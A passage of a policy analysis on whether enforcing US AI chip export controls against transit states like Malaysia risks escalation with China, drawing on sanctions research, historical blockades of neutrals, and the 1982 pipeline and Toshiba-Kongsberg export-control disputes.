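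Peterson and Drury (2011), in *Sanctioning Violence*, looked instead at countries that had no part in the sanctions. Their data for 1914 to 2000 consist of directed dyads, or ordered pairs of countries, with separate entries for India's behaviour towards Pakistan and Pakistan's towards India, so the data show who started a dispute. They found that a country is more likely to start a MID with a state that other countries have sanctioned, particularly if a large democracy imposed the sanctions. In their view, sanctions weaken the inhibitions that normally protect a state from attack.

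Neither result transfers easily to chips. Peterson and Drury describe attacks on the sanctioned state, and so does the earlier research they build on, in which senders use force against their targets. With chips, the usual fear is that China, the sanctioned state, would use force. China is also a nuclear power, and its neighbours seem unlikely to feel freer to attack it because the United States stopped a shipment of servers in Malaysia. Lektzian and Sprecher's theory mildly supports enforcement, since a control that loses the sender sales and goodwill is a more convincing signal than one that everybody knows how to evade.

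Both findings also have a common-cause problem, because bitter quarrels lead to sanctions as well as armed clashes. Suppose that sanctions have no effect on clashes, and that 100 of 1,000 pairs of countries are in a bitter quarrel. Half of those 100 pairs have sanctions and 10% have a clash. Among the 900 calm pairs, 1% have sanctions and 1% have a clash. A researcher who ignored the quarrels would still find clashes in 8.6% of the pairs with sanctions and 1.5% of the pairs without, and might conclude that sanctions multiply the risk almost sixfold.

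Researchers can adjust for distance, alliances and past disputes, but nobody has a good measure of how hostile two governments were just before a sanction. Causation can also run the other way, since governments often impose sanctions because fighting has already begun. The studies are decent evidence that sanctions and force go together, weaker evidence that sanctions cause force, and even weaker evidence about the effects of a control on one kind of product.

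Farzanegan and Gutmann (2025) come a little closer to measuring the effect of enforcement, because they study increases in the intensity of sanctions and not just their existence. After controlling for economic performance and oil revenues, they found that a sudden increase in intensity raised the risk of conflict inside the target country. The risk of civil disorder and terrorism rose, but the risk of civil war did not. This suggests that tightening a measure can have effects beyond those of imposing it. However, broad sanctions hurt most of the population, and a shortage of AI chips is unlikely to cause similar unrest in China.

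### Which countries keep trading

Political scientists call it sanctions busting when a third country's trade with or aid to a sanctioned country undermines the sanctions. The term is broader than diversion because much of this trade is legal in the third country.

The political scientist Bryan Early analysed 96 episodes of American sanctions between 1950 and 2002 in *Busted Sanctions* (2015). Sanctions were less likely to succeed if a third country traded heavily on the target's behalf. They also did worse against targets whose foreign aid was rising and better against those whose aid was falling. In *Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies* (Cato Unbound, 2014), Early wrote that sanctions rarely succeed when the target gets significant support of this kind.

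Governments give aid to sanctioned states for political reasons, as the Soviet Union did on a massive scale to sustain Cuba, but trade with those states is mostly for profit. Early found that the countries most likely to trade with a sanctioned state have large, open economies, are close to it and already do business with it. Malaysia and Singapore have very open economies, are fairly near China and trade with it heavily, although neither economy is especially large. Their part in the chip trade therefore needs no political explanation, and a government that is mainly protecting business has less reason to turn a dispute over smuggling into a quarrel with Washington.

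Countries allied with the target are more likely to bust sanctions, and surprisingly, so are countries allied with the United States. In *Sleeping With Your Friends' Enemies*, Early studied 77 cases from 1950 to 1990 and found that close allies of the country imposing sanctions were more likely than other states to trade on the target's behalf. His main example is the United Arab Emirates, which became an American military ally in 1994. Dubai was still the leading place for evading American sanctions on Iran, and even American firms used it.

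Drezner's theory that friends of the sender concede more readily seems to contradict this. Both could be true if allies trade freely because they expect Washington to be lenient, then give way when it is not. The Emirati case supports this reading, because Early reports that changes in American policy between 2006 and 2013 finally began to curb the trade. *Do US Military Deployments Reduce Sanctions Busting?*, a post by researchers, examines a related question about countries that host American troops and concludes "it depends". The effect of a security tie may well vary with how much a country stands to earn, and a model that estimates one effect for all countries would not show that.

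### Why coalitions lose members

Drezner's 2000 study of coalitions used 110 cases from Hufbauer's dataset, covering 1914 to 1990. He scored each sanction's success from 1 (failure) to 4 (complete success) and other countries' help to the main sender from 1 (none) to 4 (significant). In 61 cases no other country helped.

More cooperation on sanctions was associated with less success unless an international organisation backed them. Drezner's ordered probit model gives a coefficient of −0.56 for one extra step of cooperation, and the standard error implies a 95% interval from about −0.97 to −0.14. If an effort had an even chance of reaching a given level of success, one more step of cooperation would cut that chance to about 29%, with an interval from 17% to 44%.

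The coefficients allow a fuller comparison that includes the extra economic harm a bigger coalition does. A sender with an even chance when acting alone would have roughly a 10% chance when leading a large informal coalition, and about a 75% chance if an international organisation backed that coalition. These last two figures are rough because only ten of the cases involved cooperation on that scale.

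Drezner then tested whether smugglers or governments were undermining the coalitions. If smugglers had been undoing the sanctions, larger coalitions should have hurt the target no more than small ones. But the cost to the target rose from about 1% of its national product when the sender acted alone to 3.6% with significant cooperation. He concluded that private smuggling did relatively little damage and that governments undermined the sanctions by going back on their promises, which gave the target a reason to wait.

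His example is the American grain embargo of 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The other main exporters promised not to replace the lost American sales. Within days the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25% above the market price, and Argentina withdrew. Australia and Canada later increased their sales, and the Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes that year. President Reagan lifted the embargo soon after taking office.

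Moscow responded to the embargo by paying a third country, which the response scale does not capture because it ranks only hostile acts. China could likewise offer third countries investment or cheap Huawei chips, and Washington might then be losing a dispute that looked calm.

Other parts of the comparison fit badly. Several countries export grain, but only a handful of firms make advanced chips, so no other government can step in as a supplier as Argentina did. But smugglers probably matter more for chips than they did in Drezner's cases, because a $400,000 server is far easier to hide than $400,000 worth of wheat.

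### When targets hit back

Researchers have studied whether sanctions succeed much more than whether targets retaliate. In the working paper *Sanctions, Countersanctions, and Power*, Mertens examines when targets respond with sanctions of their own. About a fifth of the sanctions in TIES come from senders weaker than their target. Mertens expects these senders to face more retaliation, since a strong target can sustain a long economic fight. He also expects support from an international organisation to reduce the risk, because it makes the original sanction look more legitimate and signals to the target that other countries may join in.

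Weak states mostly avoid sanctioning strong ones, so Mertens uses a two-stage model that first estimates which states sanction which others, then estimates retaliation among those cases. The results support both expectations and are consistent with two earlier studies he cites, in which the size of the economies involved predicted retaliation.

Drezner's theory predicted concessions from Malaysia, and Mertens's account suggests that Malaysia would also be unlikely to retaliate, because its economy is a small fraction of the size of America's. China's case is different because its economy is close enough in size to America's to sustain a long dispute, and no international organisation has endorsed the chip controls. Mertens also notes that control over a chokepoint in world trade can give a state more power than its size suggests, and China has such control over some minerals.

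Mertens also argues that governments retaliate partly to impress audiences at home and abroad. If so, they may retaliate less over smuggling than over a new control, because a leader can win approval by defying an American embargo but would find it awkward to champion a dealer who had forged customs papers.

### Has anyone measured enforcement against transit states?

None of these studies compares cases in which the sender acted against a transit state with cases in which it did not.

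| Study | What varies between cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lektzian and Sprecher | Whether a country has imposed sanctions | Military force |
| Peterson and Drury | Whether other countries have sanctioned a state | Disputes that outsiders start with that state |
| Farzanegan and Gutmann | Intensity of sanctions | Conflict inside the target |
| Early | Third-country trade and aid | Success of American sanctions |
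| Drezner | Cooperation among senders | Success and size of concessions |
| Mertens | Strength and backing of the sender | Retaliatory sanctions |

The closest study, Early and Peterson's *The Enforcement of U.S. Economic Sanctions and Global De-risking Behavior* (2023), relates American enforcement to de-risking, in which banks and other firms drop customers or whole markets to avoid the chance of a penalty. It is relevant to whether a Singaporean bank would stop financing a server dealer, but not to how the governments of Singapore or China would react.

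Drezner's finding that targets concede more when sanctions cost them more is indirect evidence that closing a leak should, in principle, make concessions more likely. He estimates that a further loss of 1% of national product would raise the chance of success from 50% to about 57%. For China, that loss would be around $190 billion a year. The unexplained server trade with Malaysia came to about $3.2 billion over two years, too little for his model to predict a visible effect. The chips' purchase price is a poor guide to their value for China's AI industry, but it is the kind of cost these datasets record.

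A direct test would need a dated list of American actions against firms and governments in transit states, a separate list of changes to the controls on China, and a graded record of how each government responded. Much of the first list would be easy to compile, because BIS publishes its Entity List additions by country. Researchers could then check whether Chinese responses cluster after the third-country actions in periods when the controls on China did not change.

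The number of events would still be too small to reveal much about the risk of rare disasters. If China had responded to 20 enforcement actions without once using force, that record would be compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with a true risk of up to 14% per action. Few people would put the risk anywhere near that high, but they would have to base a lower estimate on something other than the count.

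### Major powers and single technologies

Statistical evidence supports the previous section's claim that senders avoid cases in which they expect trouble. Peksen and Peterson (2016), in *Sanctions and Alternate Markets*, studied American sanctions from 1950 to 2005, measuring a target's chances of finding other trading partners by the economic weight of its allies. The United States was less likely to impose sanctions when those chances were good. The sanctions in the datasets are thus disproportionately ones that the sender expected to be hard to evade. The chip controls may be an exception, since the United States imposed them on the world's largest trading nation.

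Few of the targets in TIES resemble China, which is the target in 3.2% of cases, or about 45. The dataset includes ordinary trade disputes as well as security disputes. The United States is the most frequent target, with 103 cases, followed by Japan and South Korea, which are American allies. The data stop in 2005, when China's economy was about an eighth of its present size in dollars. A Chinese government that chose not to retaliate in 1995 had far fewer ways to do so than the government has now.

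Most of the research also concerns measures meant to hurt an economy or government enough to change its behaviour. A chip control is meant to slow one industry and can succeed without China conceding anything, so the success scores in TIES and Hufbauer's dataset do not measure whether it achieved its purpose. The harm from a chip control also grows over time. A country that loses its oil imports knows within weeks how much it has been hurt, but China may need years to find out how much a missing shipment of chips has set back its AI companies. Retaliation could therefore come long after the enforcement that prompted it, and a study that looked for a response in the same year would miss it.

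## Wartime blockades and the neutral countries behind them

Wartime efforts to stop trade through third countries are well documented. When a navy closed an enemy's ports, merchants sent goods through a neighboring neutral country, and the blockading government had to decide what to do about the neutral. International law let neutrals trade with both sides, with two main exceptions. A warship could stop a neutral ship that tried to enter a blockaded port, and it could seize contraband, meaning goods of military use on their way to the enemy. A prize court, a national court applying international law, then decided whether the captor could keep the ship and its cargo.

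| War | Sender state | Target state | Transit states |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Civil War, 1861–65 | United States (the Union) | Confederacy | Britain, through Nassau in the Bahamas; Mexico, through Matamoros |
| First World War, 1914–18 | Britain | Germany | Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden |
| Japan's war in China, from 1937 | Japan | China | Britain, through Burma; France, through Indochina |

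In all three wars, the sender and the target were fighting before anyone closed a route. Their dispute was already at step 5 of the response scale, military action, so by definition neither could escalate against the other. But the cases can show whether closing a route drew a neutral country into the dispute or led the target to attack one.

### Nassau and Matamoros, 1861–65

The Union declared a blockade of some 3,500 miles of Confederate coast in April 1861. The Confederacy had little industry and bought much of what it needed from Britain. Ocean-going ships took the goods as far as Nassau, where dockers moved them to fast steamers that slipped past the Union's warships. In May 1863 Earl Russell, the British foreign secretary, told the House of Lords that, according to a British consul, every cargo to reach Charleston made a million dollars (Hansard).

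The second route led to Matamoros, a Mexican town about forty miles up the Rio Grande, across from Brownsville, Texas. Half of the river's mouth belonged to Mexico, so the Union could hardly blockade it without closing a neutral port. Matamoros had been unimportant before the war but quickly became very busy.

The Union's first measure was close to a modern export control. The customs collector at New York refused to clear coal, shoes, quinine and other goods for Nassau when he suspected that they would go on to the Confederacy. He judged this partly by comparing the size of the consignments with Nassau's trade in earlier years. Russell objected that the chance of goods moving on later did not entitle the United States to stop them (Hansard, March 1863). The Union did clear goods for Matamoros, but it required the trader to post a bond promising that nothing would reach the Confederates.

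Union warships also captured British ships far from the Confederate coast. In February 1863 one took the Springbok about 150 miles from Nassau, and another took the Peterhoff, bound for Matamoros, near the Caribbean island of St Thomas. Both ships' papers showed a voyage between neutral ports. The captors relied on the doctrine of continuous voyage, under which a court treats a stop in a neutral port as part of a single journey to the goods' final destination. British judges had used a version of it against neutral traders during the wars with France.

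The U.S. Supreme Court decided both cases after the war. In *The Springbok*, it had to infer the cargo's destination from circumstantial evidence. The shipping documents concealed the contents of 1,388 of the 2,007 packages and named neither the real owners nor a buyer in Nassau. The cargo included navy buttons marked "C.S.N.", presumably for the Confederate States Navy. The bales were numbered in a series with gaps, and many of the missing numbers turned up on the Gertrude, a steamer that a Union warship had caught heading for Charleston. One of the cargo's owners also owned the Gertrude. The Court decided that the journey from London to the blockaded port was "one voyage" and condemned the whole cargo. It returned the ship because nothing proved that the shipowners had known of the plan.

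The doctrine did not extend to goods that would finish their journey over land. In *The Peterhoff*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a naval blockade could not reach trade across the Rio Grande, so merchants could lawfully ship ordinary goods to Matamoros even if they meant to supply Texas. A warship could still seize contraband at sea whenever its real destination was the enemy. The Court divided goods into military goods, goods with both military and peaceful uses, and purely peaceful goods. Goods with both uses, which would presumably include AI chips, became contraband only if they were actually going to the enemy's forces. Modern chip rules are broader because they also restrict sales to civilian buyers in China.

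The judges admitted that the Matamoros trade seriously weakened the blockade, but said the remedy lay with the government, which could have occupied the Texan bank of the river, or Matamoros itself with Mexico's consent. Union troops did take Brownsville in November 1863, and traders moved to crossings farther upriver. The Court ruled that the Peterhoff had broken no blockade, but by then the Union Navy had put the ship into service and lost it in a collision.

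### Why Britain did not escalate

Mexico was fighting a French invasion and had little reason to obstruct a profitable trade. Britain had the world's largest navy and could have made trouble. Soon after the Peterhoff's capture, Seymour FitzGerald, a Conservative politician, told the House of Commons that not one package on board could count as contraband, though the U.S. Supreme Court later identified thirty-six cases of artillery harness. In the House of Lords that May, the Marquess of Clanricarde warned that such seizures would lead to war if they continued.

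Russell disagreed. He said the government's lawyers had studied the American prize courts' judgments and found no rational ground of complaint. He also mocked shipowners who boasted of their profits from blockade-running until the Union caught them, then came to the Foreign Office protesting their innocence. The Earl of Derby, the opposition leader, thought this a satisfactory answer, but insisted that no American cruiser could stop a ship that was really bound for Nassau. The Springbok judgment later allowed such stops if the captors could show that the cargo was going further.

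After an earlier seizure near Matamoros, Russell had the British navy send at least one warship to Mexican waters as a precaution. But Vice-Admiral Alexander Milne, who commanded the British ships in the region, opposed escorting merchant ships in convoy. *Some British Opinions as to Neutral Rights, 1861 to 1865* (Baxter, 1929) quotes a letter in which Milne called it "highly undesirable" to provoke a dispute on the subject, and the Foreign Office approved his view. Courtemanche's study of Milne describes both him and Lord Lyons, the British minister in Washington, as wanting strict neutrality.

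Washington made this restraint easier. Secretary of State William Seward refused to release the Peterhoff without a trial but agreed to forward its British mail unopened (Hansard, 30 April 1863). The two governments settled small matters by letter. In *Lord Lyons to Mr. Seward*, for example, Lyons asked him to consider letting the passengers leave the ship with their belongings.

The prize courts probably mattered most. Injured shipowners could turn to them instead of the Royal Navy, and they sometimes ruled against the captors. The U.S. Supreme Court found no contraband on the Dashing Wave, a ship carrying ordinary goods from Liverpool to Matamoros. But the courts were slow. FitzGerald complained that the first judgment on the Bermuda, which a Union warship had captured in April 1862, took almost a year.

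Britain also stood to gain from a broad doctrine, because it expected to be the blockading power in its next war. Baxter notes that British diplomats and prize courts made effective use of the Civil War cases between 1914 and 1917, though this does not prove that ministers were thinking that far ahead in 1863. Affection for the Union is a less likely explanation, since historians have often seen British neutrality as leaning towards the Confederacy, as Fanthorpe (2025) observes in *‘Due Diligence’ and the British Government’s Response to Confederate Ship Procurement*.

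The Union came much closer to war with Britain by seizing people from a British ship than it ever did by seizing cargoes. *The "Trent"*, a chapter in a history of British policy, describes how Captain Charles Wilkes stopped the Trent, a British mail steamer, in November 1861 and took off two Confederate envoys. Britain demanded their release and sent thousands of troops to Canada, and the Union gave the men up.

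The other dispute concerned a bill in Congress that would have let the president close Southern ports by American law, without a blockade. *The Blockade*, from the same history, finds Russell's protests surprisingly vigorous, given how little importance Washington attached to the plan. Britain accepted seizures under rules that it used itself, but objected to Washington using domestic law to close ports that it did not control. Today's chip controls are American domestic law applied abroad, so they are closer to the port bill than to the seizures that Russell tolerated.

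On the response scale, the Union reached step 4 against British traders by seizing their property. Britain only protested (step 1) over cargoes, but threatened step 5 over the Trent. The Confederacy answered the blockade with faster ships, new routes and raids on Union merchant shipping by cruisers bought in Britain. It had no reason to attack the neutrals that supplied it. The war had begun before the blockade, and closing the Nassau route does not seem to have widened the war.

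The argument over transit continued in peacetime. In a document published by the U.S. State Department, American officials conceded that neutral merchants could sell arms but argued that a neutral government should not let its territory become a belligerent's main supply base. In 1872 an international tribunal awarded the United States $15.5 million for the damage done by the British-built cruisers, but nothing for the trade through Nassau.

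### Germany's neutral neighbours, 1914–18

Britain extended the doctrine of continuous voyage in its own wars. During the Boer War it seized foodstuffs on ships sailing from New York to Delagoa Bay, a Portuguese port with a railway to the Transvaal, one of the two Boer republics. Campbell, in *Trading with the Enemy*, treats the British justification as both an extension of the doctrine and something more, since the ships were sailing between neutral ports. In 1914 the doctrine became central to British strategy because the Royal Navy could close Germany's ports but not Rotterdam or Copenhagen.

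Goods passed through those ports and then went by barge or rail into Germany. American exporters who had sold lard to Hamburg now sold it to Denmark. In the Kim case, a British prize court considered four ships that had carried more than 19 million pounds of lard towards Copenhagen within about three weeks. Before the war, Denmark had imported less than 1.5 million pounds a year. The judge concluded that most of the cargo was going to Germany and condemned it. Baxter lists the Kim among the cases that drew on Civil War precedents. The court went further than the American judges had, relying heavily on national trade statistics and following goods over a land frontier when they could serve either soldiers or civilians.

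Stopping ships one at a time was slow and widely resented, so Britain looked for someone in the importing country to do the checking. Dutch bankers, merchants and shipowners founded the Netherlands Overseas Trust in November 1914. Britain let goods through if the importer consigned them to the Trust, which made each buyer sign a contract not to resell them to Germany and collected a heavy penalty from anyone who did. Because the Trust was a private company, the Dutch government could tell Germany that it had made no agreement with Britain.

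From 1915 Britain also rationed neutral countries' imports. It estimated how much of a commodity each country had used before the war and tried to stop anything above that amount, whether or not it could prove that a particular cargo was bound for Germany. In July 1916 it published a blacklist that included more than eighty American firms and forbade British subjects to deal with them.

The Trust controlled imports but not what Dutch farmers grew, which left a large gap. Farmers sold Germany butter, meat and potatoes, some of it produced with imported fodder and fertiliser. In 1916 Britain detained Dutch fishing boats and held back supplies until the Dutch agreed to sell it a share of their produce. The Netherlands protested, bargained and mostly complied. The Scandinavian countries made similar arrangements, Sweden more grudgingly than the others.

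The United States was not a transit state, but the goods were often American. Washington sent several long notes of protest, and the blacklist angered President Woodrow Wilson, who privately called it "the last straw". In September 1916 Congress gave him power to retaliate by refusing harbour clearance to ships and restricting imports, but he never used it. By the time Congress acted, American exports to Britain and its allies had risen from roughly $800 million a year to more than $3 billion, a gain far larger than exporters' losses in Germany. Britain had also reduced some of the harm to American interests, for example by secretly agreeing to support the price of American cotton when it declared cotton contraband in 1915.

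Germany attacked neutral shipping instead. On 4 February 1915 it declared the waters around Britain and Ireland a war zone, in which submarines would sink enemy merchant ships and might hit neutral ones by mistake. Germany called this a reprisal for Britain's illegal interference with neutral trade, and complained that the neutrals had tolerated that interference. In March, Britain announced that it would stop all goods going to or from Germany, and called this a reprisal for the submarine campaign. Each government presented its own step as a response to the other's, as in Jervis's spiral model.

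Germany's later conduct fits its stated reason less well. In May 1916, after the United States threatened to break off relations, Germany promised not to sink merchant ships without warning, on condition that Washington made Britain respect the law too. Over the next nine months Britain published the blacklist and increased its pressure on the neutrals, yet Germany largely kept its promise. If enforcement against third countries had been the main trigger, Germany should have resumed sinking ships without warning in the summer of 1916.

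Germany resumed unrestricted attacks in February 1917, when its military prospects had changed. By then it had more than a hundred submarines ready for service, up from fewer than thirty at the start of the first campaign. In December 1916 Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, the chief of the naval staff, had calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would force Britain to make peace within five months. He expected the United States to enter the war but thought it would arrive too late to matter. He based his argument on tonnage and harvests, and it had very little to do with the Netherlands.

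The British blockade contributed to Germany's decision to resume unrestricted submarine warfare in 1917. Germans were hungry in the winter of 1916–17, partly because Britain had restricted trade through neutral countries, and hunger made a quick victory more attractive. Enforcement gave Germany a public justification and part of its motive, but the war itself and Germany's larger submarine fleet explain the decision better. The decision was an escalation, since it moved Germany and the United States from diplomatic protest to war.

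Germany treated the transit states differently on land and at sea. Before the war Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, decided against invading the Netherlands because he wanted it as a "windpipe" through which a blockaded Germany could breathe. The German army never invaded, even after Britain restricted trade through the country. At sea, submarines and mines destroyed about half of Norway's merchant fleet and killed some 2,000 sailors. A transit state could thus comply with the sender under protest and still suffer from the target's campaign.

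After the United States entered the war, it stopped defending neutral traders and began to ration them. In March 1918 the American and British governments seized well over a hundred Dutch ships in their ports, a clear case of step 4. A few weeks later Germany threatened the Netherlands to get sand and gravel across Dutch territory to the front. The Dutch made concessions to Germany as well and stayed out of the war.

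### The roads into China, 1937–41

Japan had occupied most of China's ports by the end of 1938. Supplies for the Chinese government, which had retreated inland to Chongqing, came mainly by a French railway from Haiphong in Indochina and by the Burma Road, a new mountain road from British-ruled Burma to Kunming in China. Japan never declared war on China, partly because a declaration might have led the United States to cut off supplies to Japan, so it could not claim a belligerent's right to search and seize neutral ships. Instead, it put pressure directly on the governments that controlled these routes.

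Germany's victory over France in June 1940 allowed Japan to press France and Britain to cut off supplies to China. France agreed that month to stop military supplies on the railway from Indochina and to admit Japanese inspectors. Japan also demanded that Britain close the Burma Road. Winston Churchill's government, expecting a German invasion, agreed in July to bar arms, petrol, lorries and railway materials for three months. The closure fell in the rainy season, when the road could carry little anyway. After Britain reopened it in October, Japan bombed the Chinese section but did not attack Burma for more than a year.

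Compliance gave Indochina much less protection. In September 1940 French officials agreed to let Japan station troops and use airfields in the north, but Japanese units still crossed the border and fought the French garrison for several days. China had protested against the closures and was already tearing up the railway on its own side of the frontier to slow an invasion. Indochina had given way at almost every stage, yet Japan reached step 5 against it because Japan wanted bases for attacking China as well as an end to the traffic.

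On 26 September a fourth country, the United States, responded by announcing an embargo on iron and steel scrap, which Japan's steel industry needed. This was a broad trade measure, at step 3. The occupation seems to have been the immediate cause, but Washington had already restricted aviation fuel and the best grades of scrap in July, and it wanted scrap for its own rearmament. Japan was also a day away from signing an alliance with Germany and Italy.

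In July 1941 Japan moved into southern Indochina, where airfields and harbours brought British Malaya and the oil of the Dutch East Indies within reach. The move had little to do with supplies for China. The United States froze Japanese assets on 26 July, Britain and the Dutch did the same, and the freeze soon became an almost complete oil embargo. Japan had been buying roughly four-fifths of its oil from the United States. At a conference in September its leaders resolved to be ready for war by late October if negotiations failed, and the navy's chief of staff warned that their stocks were shrinking every day. Copeland's theory explains this decision by Japan's falling expectations of trade.

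Closing a transit route contributed to a wider war more clearly in this case than in the other two. But Japan closed the route by occupying another country's territory, and the two American measures were responses to that occupation. By contrast, when Japan used only threats to get Britain to close the Burma Road, Washington objected but imposed no comparable embargo. By the most dangerous step, in July 1941, Japan was no longer mainly trying to stop transshipment.

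### Conditions missing from the chip dispute

The United States and China are not at war. Holtzendorff could accept another enemy because Germany was already fighting several, and Japan had already fought in China for four years and lost many lives there. For Chinese leaders, using force over chips would mean going from peace to war, which is a much harder step.

Unlike the blockading powers, Washington can also refuse a licence before a server leaves the factory. The Union had no say over what British factories sold, and Britain could not tell American farmers where to send their lard, so both had to stop foreign goods at sea. Washington may still penalize a Malaysian dealer, but it does not need to board Malaysian ships, so incidents like Wilkes taking envoys off the Trent are less likely.

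A shortage of chips also works more slowly than a shortage of food or oil. Japan's navy could calculate roughly when its fuel would run out, and German officials could count the weeks to the harvest. A Chinese AI company that loses its supplier in Kuala Lumpur keeps the chips it already has. China therefore has no comparable date after which it could no longer fight, so it doesn't have that reason to act early.

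The chip dispute is harder to settle than the blockade disputes of the 1860s. Britain and the United States then accepted the same law of contraband and blockade, and a shipowner could appeal to a court that claimed to apply it. A Malaysian data centre or a Chinese buyer cannot challenge an American licensing decision in any international court. Their governments have to complain on their behalf, so a commercial grievance becomes a diplomatic one sooner.

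The Dutch arrangement is a closer parallel to chip controls than the naval seizures are. Malaysia's permit requirement for AI chips, like the Trust, makes someone inside the transit country responsible for where the goods end up, but in Malaysia that is openly the government. Because the Trust was nominally a private company, Germany had a reason to tolerate it. A transit government that enforces chip controls in its own name, after a public request from the United States, cannot claim that the controls are private if China objects.

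## Export controls enforced through allies and transit states, 1982 to 2021

The United States and China are at peace, so the closest precedents for the chip dispute are controls that a sender enforced through other governments without being at war with the target. Five such cases between 1982 and 2021 had very different outcomes. Only Yugoslavia's neighbours and the United Arab Emirates were transit states in the strict sense. In the pipeline and Toshiba disputes, allied firms made the goods, and in the Huawei case, Canada arrested an executive.

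### The Siberian pipeline, 1982

In the early 1980s West Germany, France and Italy wanted to buy more Soviet gas, and the Soviet Union was building a pipeline from western Siberia to deliver it, largely with European and Japanese equipment. President Ronald Reagan thought the pipeline would make America's allies dependent on Moscow. When Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, he blamed the Soviet Union. He required a licence to export equipment for moving and refining oil and gas to the Soviet Union, and his officials then issued none. *Technology and East-West Trade* (1983), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, explains that the rule also covered American parts already abroad, so European firms could no longer use General Electric rotors and blades in the gas turbines they had contracted to supply for the pipeline.

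This left a gap, because the French company Alsthom-Atlantique could make the same rotors under a General Electric licence. In February 1982 the State Department opposed extending the ban to foreign subsidiaries and licence holders. One of its reasons, according to a paper in the CIA's *Clarification of the Scope of the December 30 1981 Sanctions* (1982), was that it was still trying to get the allies to adopt similar measures.

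In June 1982 the Western leaders signed a declaration on trade with the Soviet Union at their Versailles summit. The French president, François Mitterrand, soon denied that it would affect French lending to Moscow (Cogswell 1984, *In the Wake of the Pipeline Embargo*). The national security adviser, William Clark, then called a meeting for 18 June. According to Time's *The Shakeup at State*, he knew that Secretary of State Alexander Haig would be in New York that day, seeing the Soviet foreign minister. At the meeting Reagan extended the ban to equipment made abroad by subsidiaries of American companies, or by foreign companies under American licences. Reagan said he did this because little had changed in Poland (Reagan 1982, *Statement on the Extension of United States Sanctions*). Haig resigned a week later.

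The new rule applied even to machines with no American parts. It also applied to contracts that firms had already signed, so a company that obeyed it would owe Moscow damages. Cogswell points out that a French company could have come under the rule if its French owner took a holiday in the United States.

The European Community (1982) sent Washington a formal protest on 12 August. It argued that a state may regulate what happens on its own territory and what its own nationals do, and that the American rule met neither test, because the companies were registered and acting in Europe and goods and technology have no nationality. It said Washington could not plead self-defence, because it had based the rule on the foreign-policy section of its export law, not the national-security section. The Community added that American law penalizes American firms for joining certain foreign boycotts, so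 Washington was doing to European companies what it would not accept for its own.

Much of this would apply to the foreign direct product rule. But BIS justifies the chip rules on national security grounds, so the self-defence point would be harder to make today.

Allied governments did more than protest. On 30 June Britain invoked a 1980 law, the Protection of Trading Interests Act, against the American regulations. Hansard (1982) records the trade secretary, Lord Cockfield, telling the House of Lords in August that the embargo extended American jurisdiction in a way "repugnant in international law". The government directed John Brown Engineering, a Scottish turbine maker, to carry out its contract. Margaret Thatcher was as close to Reagan as any foreign leader, and the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *1982 Apr 19* file list quotes her message to him of 30 July, in which she was "very anxious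 that this matter should not be allowed to escalate". She still defended the direction, explaining in a letter held by the foundation that it helped John Brown, which could use it as a defence in American courts.

A Dutch court ordered the local subsidiary of a Texan firm to deliver the seismic equipment it had sold for use in the Soviet Union. France ordered Dresser France, also a subsidiary of a Texan firm, to ship three compressors. According to a newspaper report in New Zealand's Papers Past archive, the company delayed the freighter Borodine for three days while diplomats tried to resolve the dispute. When the ship sailed for Riga on 26 August, the US Commerce Department immediately barred Dresser France from all American goods, services and technology. It imposed the same ban on Creusot-Loire, a French state-owned company that an American official accused of having "aided, encouraged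 and abetted" the shipment.

Washington soon began to retreat. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, it narrowed the order against Dresser in early September to oil and gas equipment, and firms in Britain, Italy and West Germany later received only the narrower order. On 13 November Reagan lifted all the pipeline sanctions, which he presented in his radio address as the result of a new agreement among the allies. They would sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied the alternatives, strengthen controls on strategic goods, and monitor lending to Moscow. France announced that it "was not a party to the agreement", according to Ultimate70s' *Saturday November 13, 1982* (1982), a digest of New York Times reports.

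None of the governments escalated on the response scale after June. The extended ban was a broad trade measure, at step 3, and the American orders against particular firms were at step 2. European governments' orders to their own companies to honour their contracts count as protest, at step 1, because they penalized nobody abroad. Washington still lost the dispute, because it could punish the companies but could not stop their governments from intervening.

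The two American measures can also be roughly compared, since both had the same target and affected the same allies. Allied governments took legal countermeasures only after the second. The December rule applied to American parts, as American re-export controls often did. The June rule covered European goods and existing contracts, and it came after six months of allied refusals. Other grievances had also built up by then. Europeans thought it hypocritical that Reagan had lifted the embargo on American grain sales to Moscow while blocking sales of European manufactured goods. Malaysian officials could make the same complaint about direct American sales of the H200 to China.

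Moscow had little reason to retaliate, since the embargo split its opponents. It would also have struggled to know what would satisfy Washington. The Office of Technology Assessment lists five purposes that American officials gave for the embargo at various times, from protesting against martial law to denying Moscow income from gas. According to its report, the embargo may have delayed the pipeline, but large Soviet projects usually ran late anyway, and even keen supporters of the embargo did not claim that it would stop this one.

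### Toshiba and Kongsberg, 1987

The next dispute arose because firms broke rules that their own governments had accepted. Japan and Norway belonged to CoCom, the Western export-control arrangement. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines that could shape ship propellers. The Norwegian state arms maker Kongsberg supplied the controllers. Both companies had export approval from their governments, but King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg case* explains that they got it by falsely describing the equipment. The firms evaded the controls from allied countries, without using a transit state.

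Accounts differ on how the sale came to light. In one, an employee of a trading company that had taken part tried to blackmail his colleagues and then reported the sale to CoCom in Paris. In the other, the Pentagon noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and traced the change to the sale. According to the Christian Science Monitor, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which issued export licences, received a tip but simply believed the company's denials.

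The affair became public in 1987, when Americans were already angry about Japan's trade surplus. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. The Heritage Foundation's *Is Tokyo Fulfilling Lenin's Prediction?* reports that the House of Representatives voted to ban the sale of Toshiba products at military bases, and the Senate considered halting all Toshiba imports for two years. Some bills went beyond the guilty firms. The CIA's *Administration Position Paper on COCOM Countries' Control Standards* describes proposals that would have obliged the government to restrict licences to export American technology to any CoCom member with inadequate controls. These country-wide restrictions on allies would have been similar in form to the licence requirement that BIS later placed on Malaysia.

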